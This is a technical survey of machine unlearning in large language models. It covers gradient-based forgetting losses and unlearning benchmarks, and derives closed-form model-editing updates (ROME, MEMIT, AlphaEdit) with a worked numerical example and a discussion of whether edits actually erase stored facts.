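# Model editing as a method of unlearning in language models, and its limits under repeated edits

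## Unlearning requests, gradient methods and model editing

Machine unlearning means making a trained machine-learning model lose chosen data or knowledge while it keeps the rest. Researchers first applied the idea to classifiers and later to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models memorise some of their training data, including private details, passages of copyrighted novels and instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon. Much of the pressure to remove such material comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their personal data, but a language model doesn't store that data in a separate record that an engineer could delete.

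Most unlearning methods train the model a little further, with a loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that steers it away from the unwanted answers. Model editing instead makes a small, targeted change to the model. Its developers wanted to correct outdated facts, such as the name of a president, without a new round of training. Other researchers have since used it for unlearning, by editing the model to give a refusal in place of the unwanted answer.

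### The goal, and why developers do not simply retrain

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal statement of the unlearning problem. A developer has trained a model on a data set $D$, which includes a forget set $D_F$ of questions that the model should no longer be able to answer, along with their answers. The rest of the data, $D_R = D \setminus D_F$, is the retain set. The unlearned model should behave like a model trained only on $D_R$. In practice, the retain set is often only a sample of data similar to the forget set, such as questions about other novelists when the request concerns one novelist.

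The most direct way to meet this definition is to delete $D_F$ and train again from the beginning. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) calls this exact unlearning and notes that researchers often treat it as the gold standard. It requires the whole training set and repeats the most expensive step in building the model, which makes it impractical as a routine response to individual requests. The training text is also so vast that it is hard to find every passage about the target, as *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) points out, so even a developer with unlimited computing power would not know exactly what to leave out.

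Without a retrained model, researchers also have nothing to compare an unlearned model with. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by using fictional authors. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned (trained further) existing models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these authors appear in no other training data, a second copy fine-tuned on only the remaining authors can stand in for the retrained model, and producing it takes little compute.

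Yuan and colleagues asked that stand-in about authors it had not been trained on, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its replies to be hallucinations, plausible but false. A model that behaves "as if never trained" on someone's data can therefore invent parents or prizes for a person who asked to be removed. Yuan and colleagues worry that such a person might have to publish the truth to correct the invention, and they recommend that an unlearned model either produce nothing relevant or reply that it does not know.

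### Gradient unlearning

Further training of this kind, or gradient unlearning, nearly always combines a term for forgetting with a term for retaining. Liu and colleagues write the common form as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_F}\left[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R}\left[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\ell(y\mid x;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the model assigns a high probability to answer $y$ given question $x$. The response wanted after unlearning is $y_f$, and $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts. Some methods have no $y_f$ and only make the old answer less likely. In the list below, $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget and retain sets, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, $y'$ is a refusal, $\sigma$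 is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant.

- Gradient ascent minimises $-\mathbb{E}_F[\ell(y\mid x)]$. It runs training backwards, making the recorded answers less probable at each step.
- Gradient difference minimises $-\mathbb{E}_F[\ell(y\mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_R[\ell(y\mid x)]$. It adds ordinary training on the retain set.
- KL minimisation minimises $-\mathbb{E}_F[\ell(y\mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_R[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,p_\theta)]$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ, so the added term holds all next-token probabilities on retained text near their old values.
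- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises $\frac{2}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$. It pushes the old answer down relative to the original model, and more gently as the answer fades.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises $-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$. It raises a refusal and lowers the old answer together.
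- "I don't know" training minimises $\mathbb{E}_F[\ell(y'\mid x)]$, with $y'$ picked at random from 100 stock refusals. It is ordinary fine-tuning on relabelled questions.
- Answer preservation, a retaining term for use with the previous loss, minimises $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_R\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$. It penalises the model when a refusal gains on the true answer to a retained question.

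Researchers combine these methods and name the combinations after their parts. GA+GD, also called gradient difference, is gradient ascent combined with ordinary gradient descent on the retain set. IDK+AP is "I don't know" training with answer preservation.

Much of the later work responds to a defect in gradient ascent, which is that its loss has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple linear classifier, an example the model has already forgotten still yields a gradient of roughly constant size, so the weights keep drifting at a steady rate. A language model trained this way eventually produces gibberish on every subject. NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one. This factor starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so the updates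 shrink. This also weakens the unlearning, and the gradient analysis in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

Another fix is to give the forgetting term a fixed target. Yuan and colleagues train the model towards a uniform distribution over its whole vocabulary on forget-set text, so that it guesses at random there, as an untrained network would. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) applies this only to the few most likely tokens, on the grounds that these decide what the model writes and that using the full vocabulary takes unnecessary computation.

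None of this removes the conflict between the two terms. The forget set and the retain set resemble each other, often by design, so a change that lowers the probability of one invented author's birthplace tends to lower the probability of another's. Maini and colleagues observed this with gradient difference on Llama-2-7B when the model had to forget 5% of the invented authors. Accuracy fell sharply on both the forgotten authors and the remaining invented ones. It fell less for real authors and barely changed for general world facts.

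The same conflict arises in refusal training, which barely changes the probability of the old answers but raises the probability of "I don't know", even for similar questions that the model should still answer. The usual retaining terms protect the correct answers to those questions without lowering the probability of refusal, so the model gradually comes to refuse nearly all of them. When Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, "I don't know" training with an ordinary retaining term reduced the combined score on other people from 0.61 to zero, whereas answer preservation kept it at 0.53.

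A retaining term also protects only the knowledge that its sample represents. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniErase* that a retain set drawn from data close to the forget set cannot represent all of a language model's knowledge. They add that fine-tuning on a very small forget set, even as small as a single question, tends to overfit. Both problems are reasons to consider model editing.

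### Editing a fact, and editing towards a refusal

Model editing usually treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and replaces the object. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the subject is Emmanuel Macron, the relation is "is the President of" and the object is France. The edit replaces France with England, and the model should then complete the sentence with England while its other knowledge stays the same. Closed-form edits such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute the weight change with a least-squares formula. Other editors leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in a side memory, which the model uses when an input matches a stored edit.

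Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define an edit's scope as the edited question and its close equivalents, such as rephrasings. They consider an edit successful if the model gives the new answer within that scope and its answers to all other questions stay the same. Scope can be narrower than a person would expect. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, notes that ROME's edits work in only one direction because a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. Someone who wants a model to forget where they live therefore has to consider both the link from their name to their address and the link from the address to their name.

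The formal link to unlearning comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*. Write $f_0$ for the original model, $f$ for the changed one and $X$ for the targeted questions. Editing requires

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y^{*} & \text{if } x\in X\\ f_0(x) & \text{if } x\notin X\end{cases}$$

where $y^{*}$ is the new answer. Unlearning requires

$$f(x)\;\begin{cases} \neq y & \text{if } x\in X\\ = f_0(x) & \text{if } x\notin X\end{cases}$$

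where $y$ is the old answer. The lower lines match. The upper lines differ only in that editing names an answer and unlearning excludes one. Li and colleagues close the gap by choosing a refusal, written $\varnothing$, as the substitute answer:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } x\in X\\ f_0(x) & \text{if } x\notin X\end{cases}$$

Any model that meets this last condition also meets the unlearning condition, since a refusal is not the old answer. But a model can also meet the unlearning condition without refusing, by giving a wrong name, an empty string or random characters, and gradient methods produce such outputs.

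The middle definition is much weaker than the goal of matching a retrained model, because it constrains the model's outputs but not what its weights still contain. Li and colleagues defend the refusal by arguing that a properly unlearned model should treat the forgotten question as it treats any unfamiliar one, and that developers generally train chat models to admit ignorance. The results for the invented authors fit this argument poorly, because the stand-in for a retrained model mostly made up answers. It had just been fine-tuned on many questions that all had confident answers, which may have taught it to answer anything. It seems safer to regard the refusal as a sensible choice of behaviour than as a prediction of how a retrained model would respond.

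Liu and colleagues distinguish unlearning from model editing, though they grant that the two share algorithms and can have the same aim when an edit is meant to erase knowledge. An editor always knows what the model should answer afterward, but the right response after unlearning is sometimes unknown. They add that unlearning aims to eliminate the influence of the targeted knowledge altogether, without creating a new mapping from questions to answers.

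Developers can supply the missing target by deciding that the model should refuse to answer, as gradient methods of the "I don't know" type already do. However, Yu and colleagues observe that editing tools require a specific object to replace the old one, and that no existing token represents having forgotten. *UniErase* trains a new token for this purpose.

The point about influence is harder to answer. An edit towards a refusal adds a mapping from the question to "I don't know", and nothing in the definition guarantees that the old association has gone. The same objection applies to refusal training by gradient and, to some degree, to the whole field. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed gradient ascent and related methods, influence estimation for single training examples, and constrained or localised edits. They found no family of methods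 that matches a model retrained without the forget set.

### The part of the model that edits change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries one vector, or list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. For layer $i$, in the notation of Yu and colleagues,

$$h^{i} = h^{i-1} + a^{i} + m^{i}, \qquad m^{i} = W_{\text{dp}}^{i}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{up}}^{i}\,\gamma(h^{i-1}+a^{i})\right)$$

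The vector $h^{i-1}$ comes from the layer below, and the attention output $a^{i}$ brings in information from other tokens. The remaining part, $m^{i}$, comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token's vector separately. Inside the block, $\gamma$ rescales the vector, the matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ maps it to more dimensions, $\sigma$ (here an activation function, not the logistic function of the losses above) damps some entries, and the down-projection matrix $W_{\text{dp}}$ returns the result to the original number of dimensions.

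Closed-form edits change only $W_{\text{dp}}$, usually in a few layers. They treat the matrix as a memory that links keys to values. The key is the vector entering $W_{\text{dp}}$ at the last token of the subject, and the value is the matrix's output for that key. If later layers produce "France" from the value for "Emmanuel Macron", an editor can look for a slightly different matrix that gives the same key a value from which they produce "England" or a refusal.

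### Kinds of request

Deletion requests vary in size and timing. In batch unlearning, the developer handles all requests in one operation on the original model; Yu and colleagues use 400 questions at a time. In sequential unlearning, the developer handles requests one after another, applying each to the model left by the previous one. Yu and colleagues run ten rounds of 40 questions and, separately, nine rounds of 400. A single-entry request covers one question and answer. This is difficult for gradient methods because the forget set contains so little to train on, while the retain set may contain thousands of pairs.

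Yuan and colleagues extended the invented-author task to a stream of requests, until the model had to forget 90% of the data. The retain set shrank with every round, leaving less material for the retaining term. Editing research long avoided such streams. Its default test, as Yao and colleagues describe it, makes one edit, scores the model and undoes the edit before trying the next, so a high score is weak evidence of how a method will perform on the hundredth edit in a row.

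Requests also differ in breadth. Entity-level unlearning, the task Maini and colleagues set, removes everything a model knows about a person or thing. Closed-form edits start with one stated fact, so an editor who wants to remove all knowledge of a person has to assemble a list of questions that covers that person.

### Benchmarks

TOFU, the data set of invented authors, is the most widely used test; *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. It also contains questions about real authors and general world facts, used mainly to detect damage. Li and colleagues instead use these 217 questions as the knowledge to be forgotten, because the model learned the answers in its original training. Their other data set, PISTOL, has 400 questions about made-up sales and employment contracts that are linked to one another like entries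 in a database. As with the invented authors, the experimenters first teach the model this material.

Other benchmarks test the unlearning of knowledge that models already have. RETURN covers 2,492 real people from Wikipedia, with 20 questions each. *RWKU* (2024) targets 200 famous people. It has 13,131 probes of the knowledge to be forgotten, more than half of them adversarial prompts designed to elicit it, and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge. In MUSE, according to *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), a model must unlearn news articles or a series of books.

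How a model learned a fact matters when interpreting unlearning results. A fact learned through a few rounds of fine-tuning on one phrasing may be stored differently in the weights from one that appeared in thousands of training documents.

### Measures

The simplest score is ROUGE, which counts the word overlap between the model's reply and the reference answer. It should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. However, a bad reply can easily score well on ROUGE. Yuan and colleagues show an unlearned model that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then repeats the word "work" over and over, and still gets a perfect score. They therefore add checks on repetition, on similarity of meaning to the original model's reply, and on whether the reply logically supports the true answer. They define forget efficacy as one minus the average of the scores on the forget set, excluding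 the repetition check.

TOFU's own measure of forgetting, forget quality, stays closer to the formal goal. It begins with a truth ratio for each question,

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat{y}\mid x)^{1/|\hat{y}|} \text{ over five false answers } \hat{y}}{P(\tilde{y}\mid x)^{1/|\tilde{y}|}}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is a rephrased true answer and the exponents correct for length. A model that knows the fact favours the true version, and its ratio is low. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the model that never saw the forget set. Forget quality is the test's p-value: high when the two sets of ratios are indistinguishable, and below 0.05 when the test can tell them apart. This matters for editing, because a model can learn to open its reply with a refusal and still rank the true answer above the false ones.

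The companion measure, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores: ROUGE, answer probability and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, the real authors and the world facts. A harmonic mean approaches zero if any one score does, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for total failure on one of them.

Editing research scores edits on reliability, generalisation and locality, terms that Yao and colleagues set out in 2023 and that *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still uses. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates them with an edit that changes a model's answer for the American president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. Reliability is the share of edited questions that get the new answer. Generalisation is the same share for rephrasings, such as "Who currently holds the office of President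 of the United States?" Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same; the model should still name Macron as the president of France. *KLOD* (2026) reports general capability as a fourth score, since a model can pass a locality test on short factual questions and still have lost some reasoning ability.

Li and colleagues equate performance on the forget set with reliability in model editing, and performance on the retain set with locality. Generalisation deserves equal attention in unlearning, because a model that still gives the answer when the question is reworded has not usefully forgotten it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a consensus that edits generalise very poorly, but reports that several classic methods generalised unexpectedly well on the latest models in ordinary chat. Most of the unlearning experiments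 with edits used older models, including Llama-2 and Llama-3.

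## Replacing one fact with a closed-form weight update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) replaces one fact by changing one down-projection matrix. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change across several layers. Both find a key for the subject and a value for the substitute answer, then compute the weight change that links the two.

### Choosing layers by causal tracing

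ROME changes a matrix chosen through causal tracing, a way of measuring which of a model's internal vectors carry a fact. Causal tracing takes three runs on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter records every internal vector. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but puts back a single clean vector at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information necessary for the prediction.

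*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports averages over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. The researchers then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, using ten neighbouring layers at a time because single layers made little difference. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs raised it by 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre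 of the MLP effect.

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied causal tracing to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They restored clean vectors at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, and measured how much this reduced the recovery of the correct prediction. The reduction was large in the early layers and shrank after layer 8, so their method, MEMIT, edits layers 3 to 8.

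The decisive token for an individual fact can differ from the average pattern. It is "Windows" when GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" when the model gives the location of Mitsubishi Electric. A key taken from the last token of the name may work less well in such cases.

### Finding the key

The key at the subject's last token varies with the words before the subject, because attention has already mixed them in. ROME therefore puts the subject $s$ after $N$ short random passages $x_j$, which the model itself generates, and averages the resulting keys:

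$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The standard settings use ten passages of five tokens and ten passages of ten tokens. The developers tested these settings on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Removing the passages lowered the combined score for reliability, generalisation and locality from 89.2 to 86.1, while tripling their number gave no improvement.

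For unlearning, Yu and colleagues split each question into a subject and a relation and compute the key in the same way. The key depends only on the subject, so requests about a person's birthplace and employer share a key. Changing the value for that key can affect any question that names the person, including questions the model should still answer.

### Finding the value

ROME looks for a vector $v$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP output $m$ at the subject's last token. The search minimises

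$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=v}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{m:=v}[x\mid p']\,\Vert\,P[x\mid p']\right)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $o^*$ is the new answer and $p'$ is the phrase "[subject] is a". The first term makes the new answer likely after all the random passages. The second keeps the model's general description of the subject close to the original. This protection is imperfect. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The developers call this essence drift.

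The search takes up to 20 steps of gradient descent on $v$, with the model's weights frozen. Only the weight change that follows comes from a closed-form formula. MEMIT runs a similar search for a vector $\delta$ that it adds to the hidden state at the last edited layer. In GPT-J, it limits the length of $\delta$ to three quarters of the hidden state's length.

An unlearning edit only needs a different target $o^*$. Yu and colleagues use their unlearning token, while *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) uses an answer such as "Unknown". Neither search objective includes a term for the old answer, so the old answer becomes less likely only because the substitute takes up more of the total probability. It may still be the model's second most likely answer.

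### Solving for the weight change

Write $W$ for the down-projection matrix. Let the columns of $K_f$ be the keys of the facts to forget, and those of $V_f$ the new values. $K_r$ holds the retained keys, and $V_r = WK_r$ holds the values that the matrix already returns for them. The editor wants a change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_f - V_f\rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_r - V_r\rVert^2$$

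where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new associations and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. Since $V_r = WK_r$, the second term equals $\lVert \Delta K_r\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero, and dropping a factor of 2, gives

$$\left((W+\Delta)K_f - V_f\right)K_f^T + \Delta K_rK_r^T = 0$$

Collecting the terms in $\Delta$ on one side gives

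$$\Delta\left(K_rK_r^T + K_fK_f^T\right) = (V_f - WK_f)K_f^T$$

and, if the matrix in brackets has an inverse,

$$\Delta = (V_f - WK_f)\,K_f^T\left(K_rK_r^T + K_fK_f^T\right)^{-1}$$

The factor $V_f - WK_f$ is the residual, the target values minus those the matrix now returns. The factor $K_f^T$ applies the change to the forget keys, and the inverse weakens the change in directions where the retained keys have large components. Meng et al. derived this solution for MEMIT, and Yu et al. and Han et al. use it for unlearning.

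ROME solves a stricter problem. It minimises the disturbance to the retained keys on condition that the new association holds exactly, $(W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$. With $C = K_rK_r^T$, the solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}$$

ROME's update is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality constraint, whereas MEMIT relaxes it to a least-squares term, which allows a closed-form solution for many facts together. For a single fact, the two updates differ only in size. If $s = k_*^T C^{-1}k_*$, MEMIT's change is ROME's multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, so it never quite reaches the new value. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts better than MEMIT's when there were few edits,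 and they attribute this to the exact constraint.

The formula also requires using the same key throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that ROME's original code mixed averaged keys with unaveraged ones, and traced sudden collapses of edited models to this error.

### A worked example

Suppose that $W$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, so every key is its own value. The forget key is $(1, 0)$, the retained key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the editor wants the forget key to return $(0, 1)$. The residual is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. The matrix to invert is

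$$K_rK_r^T + K_fK_f^T = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is 0.64, and its inverse is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ -0.75 & 2.125\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the forget key, as a row, by this inverse gives $(1, -0.75)$, so

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0.75\\ 1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

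The edited matrix $W+\Delta$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, as intended. It sends $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.75\times 0.8,\; 0.6+0.25\times 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the retained value is unchanged.

The angle between the keys determines how large this change has to be. Any update that meets both demands has the form $\Delta = R\,u^T$, where $R$ is the residual and $u$ satisfies $u\cdot k_f = 1$ and $u\cdot k_r = 0$. The second condition makes $u$ perpendicular to the retained key. For two unit keys at angle $\theta$, the unit vector perpendicular to $k_r$ has a dot product of $\sin\theta$ with $k_f$ (choosing its sign suitably), so $u$ must have length $1/\sin\theta$. The size of the update, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is therefore

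$$\lVert\Delta\rVert = \frac{\lVert R\rVert}{\sin\theta}$$

In the example, $\cos\theta = 0.6$ and $\sin\theta = 0.8$, so the update is 1.25 times the size of the residual. When $\theta$ is 30 degrees, it is twice the size, at 10 degrees nearly six times, and at 1 degree about 57 times. An editor who wants a model to forget one novelist and remember a very similar one may therefore need a large change to the weights, which can disturb the outputs for other keys.

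With more retained keys, the editor often has to compromise. If $(0.8, -0.6)$ joins the retained keys, there are three demands on a matrix that can satisfy only two in general. The formula then gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The forget key now returns $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway to its target, while the value for $(0.6, 0.8)$ shifts to $(0.3, 1.1)$. The edit is incomplete and also damages retained knowledge. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to directions in which the retained keys have almost no component.

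### Estimating the retained keys from Wikipedia

The keys that a model came to rely on during training are unknown, but the formula needs only the product $K_rK_r^T$, which an editor can estimate from ordinary text. ROME's developers ran randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and saved the key at every token, not only at the names of subjects, until they had 100,000 keys. The average of $kk^T$ over this sample estimates $K_rK_r^T$ up to a constant factor, which cancels out of ROME's formula. An editor can compute the average once for each layer and reuse it for every edit.

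In MEMIT the constant matters, because it sets the weight of old knowledge against new. Meng and colleagues write

$$K_rK_r^T \approx \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^T\right]$$

and use $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for GPT-J. As they raised $\lambda$, unrelated answers and fluency held up better, but fewer edits succeeded. The best overall score came at about 10,000. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 4,000 for a LLaMA model, so the right value depends on the model.

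A GPT-J key has 16,384 entries, so with a weight of 15,000, the quantity $s$ from the comparison with ROME averages $16{,}384/15{,}000$, or about 1.1, over the sampled keys. At that value, a single edit closes about half the gap in the layer it changes, despite the large weight.

This estimate gives closed-form edits an advantage over gradient unlearning because it represents a broad range of text and needs no extra computation per request, but it represents close neighbours of the forget set poorly. An invented novelist appears nowhere in Wikipedia, and even a real one accounts for very few of 100,000 tokens. Suppose a neighbour in the two-key example has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the editor leaves it out of the retained keys. The update then shifts its value by 0.35 of the residual, from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.45, 0.95)$. Yu and colleagues put both the neighbouring retain set and a much larger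 set of general knowledge into $K_r$.

### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT divides each edit among layers because earlier research had found that smaller weight changes make editing more robust. Let $L$ be the last edited layer, $h^L$ the hidden state there at the subject's last token, and $z = h^L + \delta$ the state that produces the new answer. Layer $l$ then has to add

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

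to its current output. With layers 3 to 8, layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap. Its change alters the input to every later layer, so the editor runs the model again, computes new keys and measures the gap that remains. Layer 4 takes a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 takes whatever is left. At each layer the least-squares formula turns these residuals into a weight change.

Meng and colleagues tested other choices of layer on GPT-J. Editing more layers improved reliability, generalisation and locality, while edits to late MLP layers or to attention did considerably worse. They then used MEMIT to insert 10,000 CounterFact statements, and it succeeded on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of the rephrased ones. The share of neighbouring facts that passed the test fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, which has to make such edits one after another, scored about 50% on all three measures. An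 edit counts as successful in these tests if the new answer is more probable than the old one. This is a weak test for unlearning, because an edit can pass it while the old answer is still easy to find.

### How many weights change, and what an edit costs

The matrix that ROME changes in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or 10.2 million weights, about 0.7% of the model. Nearly all of these weights can change, but the update has rank one, so 8,000 numbers can describe it. MEMIT changes six matrices of 67 million weights each in GPT-J, nearly 7% of the model in total. Yu and colleagues report changing about 3.66% of the weights for unlearning, which matches the size of five down-projection matrices in Llama-3.1-8B.

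A ROME edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL and about four for GPT-J on one graphics processor (an Nvidia A6000). At the GPT-J rate, 10,000 edits take 12.3 hours. MEMIT takes 7.4 hours for the same number, including 6.5 hours to find the values one at a time. Meng and colleagues point out that those searches could run in parallel. The remaining 0.9 hours are for solving for the weights and inserting all 10,000 facts, and most of that time is spent inverting a large matrix.

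Yu and colleagues timed requests to forget a single question about an invented author. Their edit took about 12 seconds, compared with 165 to 192 seconds for eight gradient methods. Much of the difference arises because the gradient methods train on all 3,600 retained pairs for each request, while the edit uses them only through $K_rK_r^T$.

### Whether an edit changes the place where a fact is stored

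ROME's developers took the success of their edits as evidence that the middle MLP layers store facts. If they do, editing those layers might replace the stored fact itself, which is what someone requesting deletion would want. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, whether edits work better at the layers where a fact seems to be stored. They traced the facts in 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and compared the edit's success with the strength of the trace at that layer.

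The trace and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%. A layer could therefore be a good place to edit on average, as Meng and colleagues had found, even if a particular fact did not seem to be stored there.

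ROME achieved at least 96% of the possible gain in probability at every tested layer except the last, so there may have been little variation in success left to predict. But Hase and colleagues obtained the same result when they scored rephrased prompts and neighbouring facts, and again with MEMIT, with fine-tuning and on GPT-2 XL. Knowing where the fact traced to was also hardly any help with an objective closer to unlearning, in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer and inserts nothing. Across all their objectives and methods, the traced location explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success.

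Their proposed explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Because the layers' outputs add up, a strong enough signal from layer 6 can override what layers 16 to 20 contribute. That is enough for updating the name of a president, but it is a reason to doubt that the edit has removed the old association, as unlearning requires, since the weights in the other layers are unchanged.

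Causal tracing may still show where information passes during recall. Han and colleagues repeated it for 100 of the famous people in RWKU and again found larger effects from MLP blocks than from attention. They infer that knowledge about a person is stored mainly in MLP blocks and should be removed there. The results of Hase and colleagues cast doubt on whether that is the right place to remove it, although they come from short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion weights. Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer set by EasyEdit, a model-editing toolkit.

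## Protecting other knowledge with a null-space projection

When an edit conflicts with retained knowledge, MEMIT's formula compromises between the two. To avoid this, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) allows only weight changes in directions where the retained keys have almost no component. Retained keys should then return the same values as before, however large the change.

### Building the projection

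The matrix $K_rK_r^T$ has one row and one column for each entry of a key (14,336 in Llama-3-8B), however many keys went into it. Its eigenvectors $u_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and their eigenvalues are

$$\mu_i = \sum_j (u_i\cdot k_j)^2$$

where the sum runs over the retained keys. An eigenvalue of zero means that no retained key has any component in that direction. Fang and colleagues discard the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a small cut-off, collect the rest as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and form the projection

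$$P = \hat U\hat U^T$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps only the part of it that lies in the remaining directions. Doing so twice changes nothing further, so $P^2 = P$, and $P$ is also symmetric. If the discarded directions contain every retained key, then $PK_r = 0$, and a change of the form $\Delta P$ gives

$$(W+\Delta P)K_r = WK_r + \Delta PK_r = WK_r$$

The remaining directions form the null space, after which the method is named. $P$ does not depend on the request, so an editor can compute it once for each layer and reuse it.

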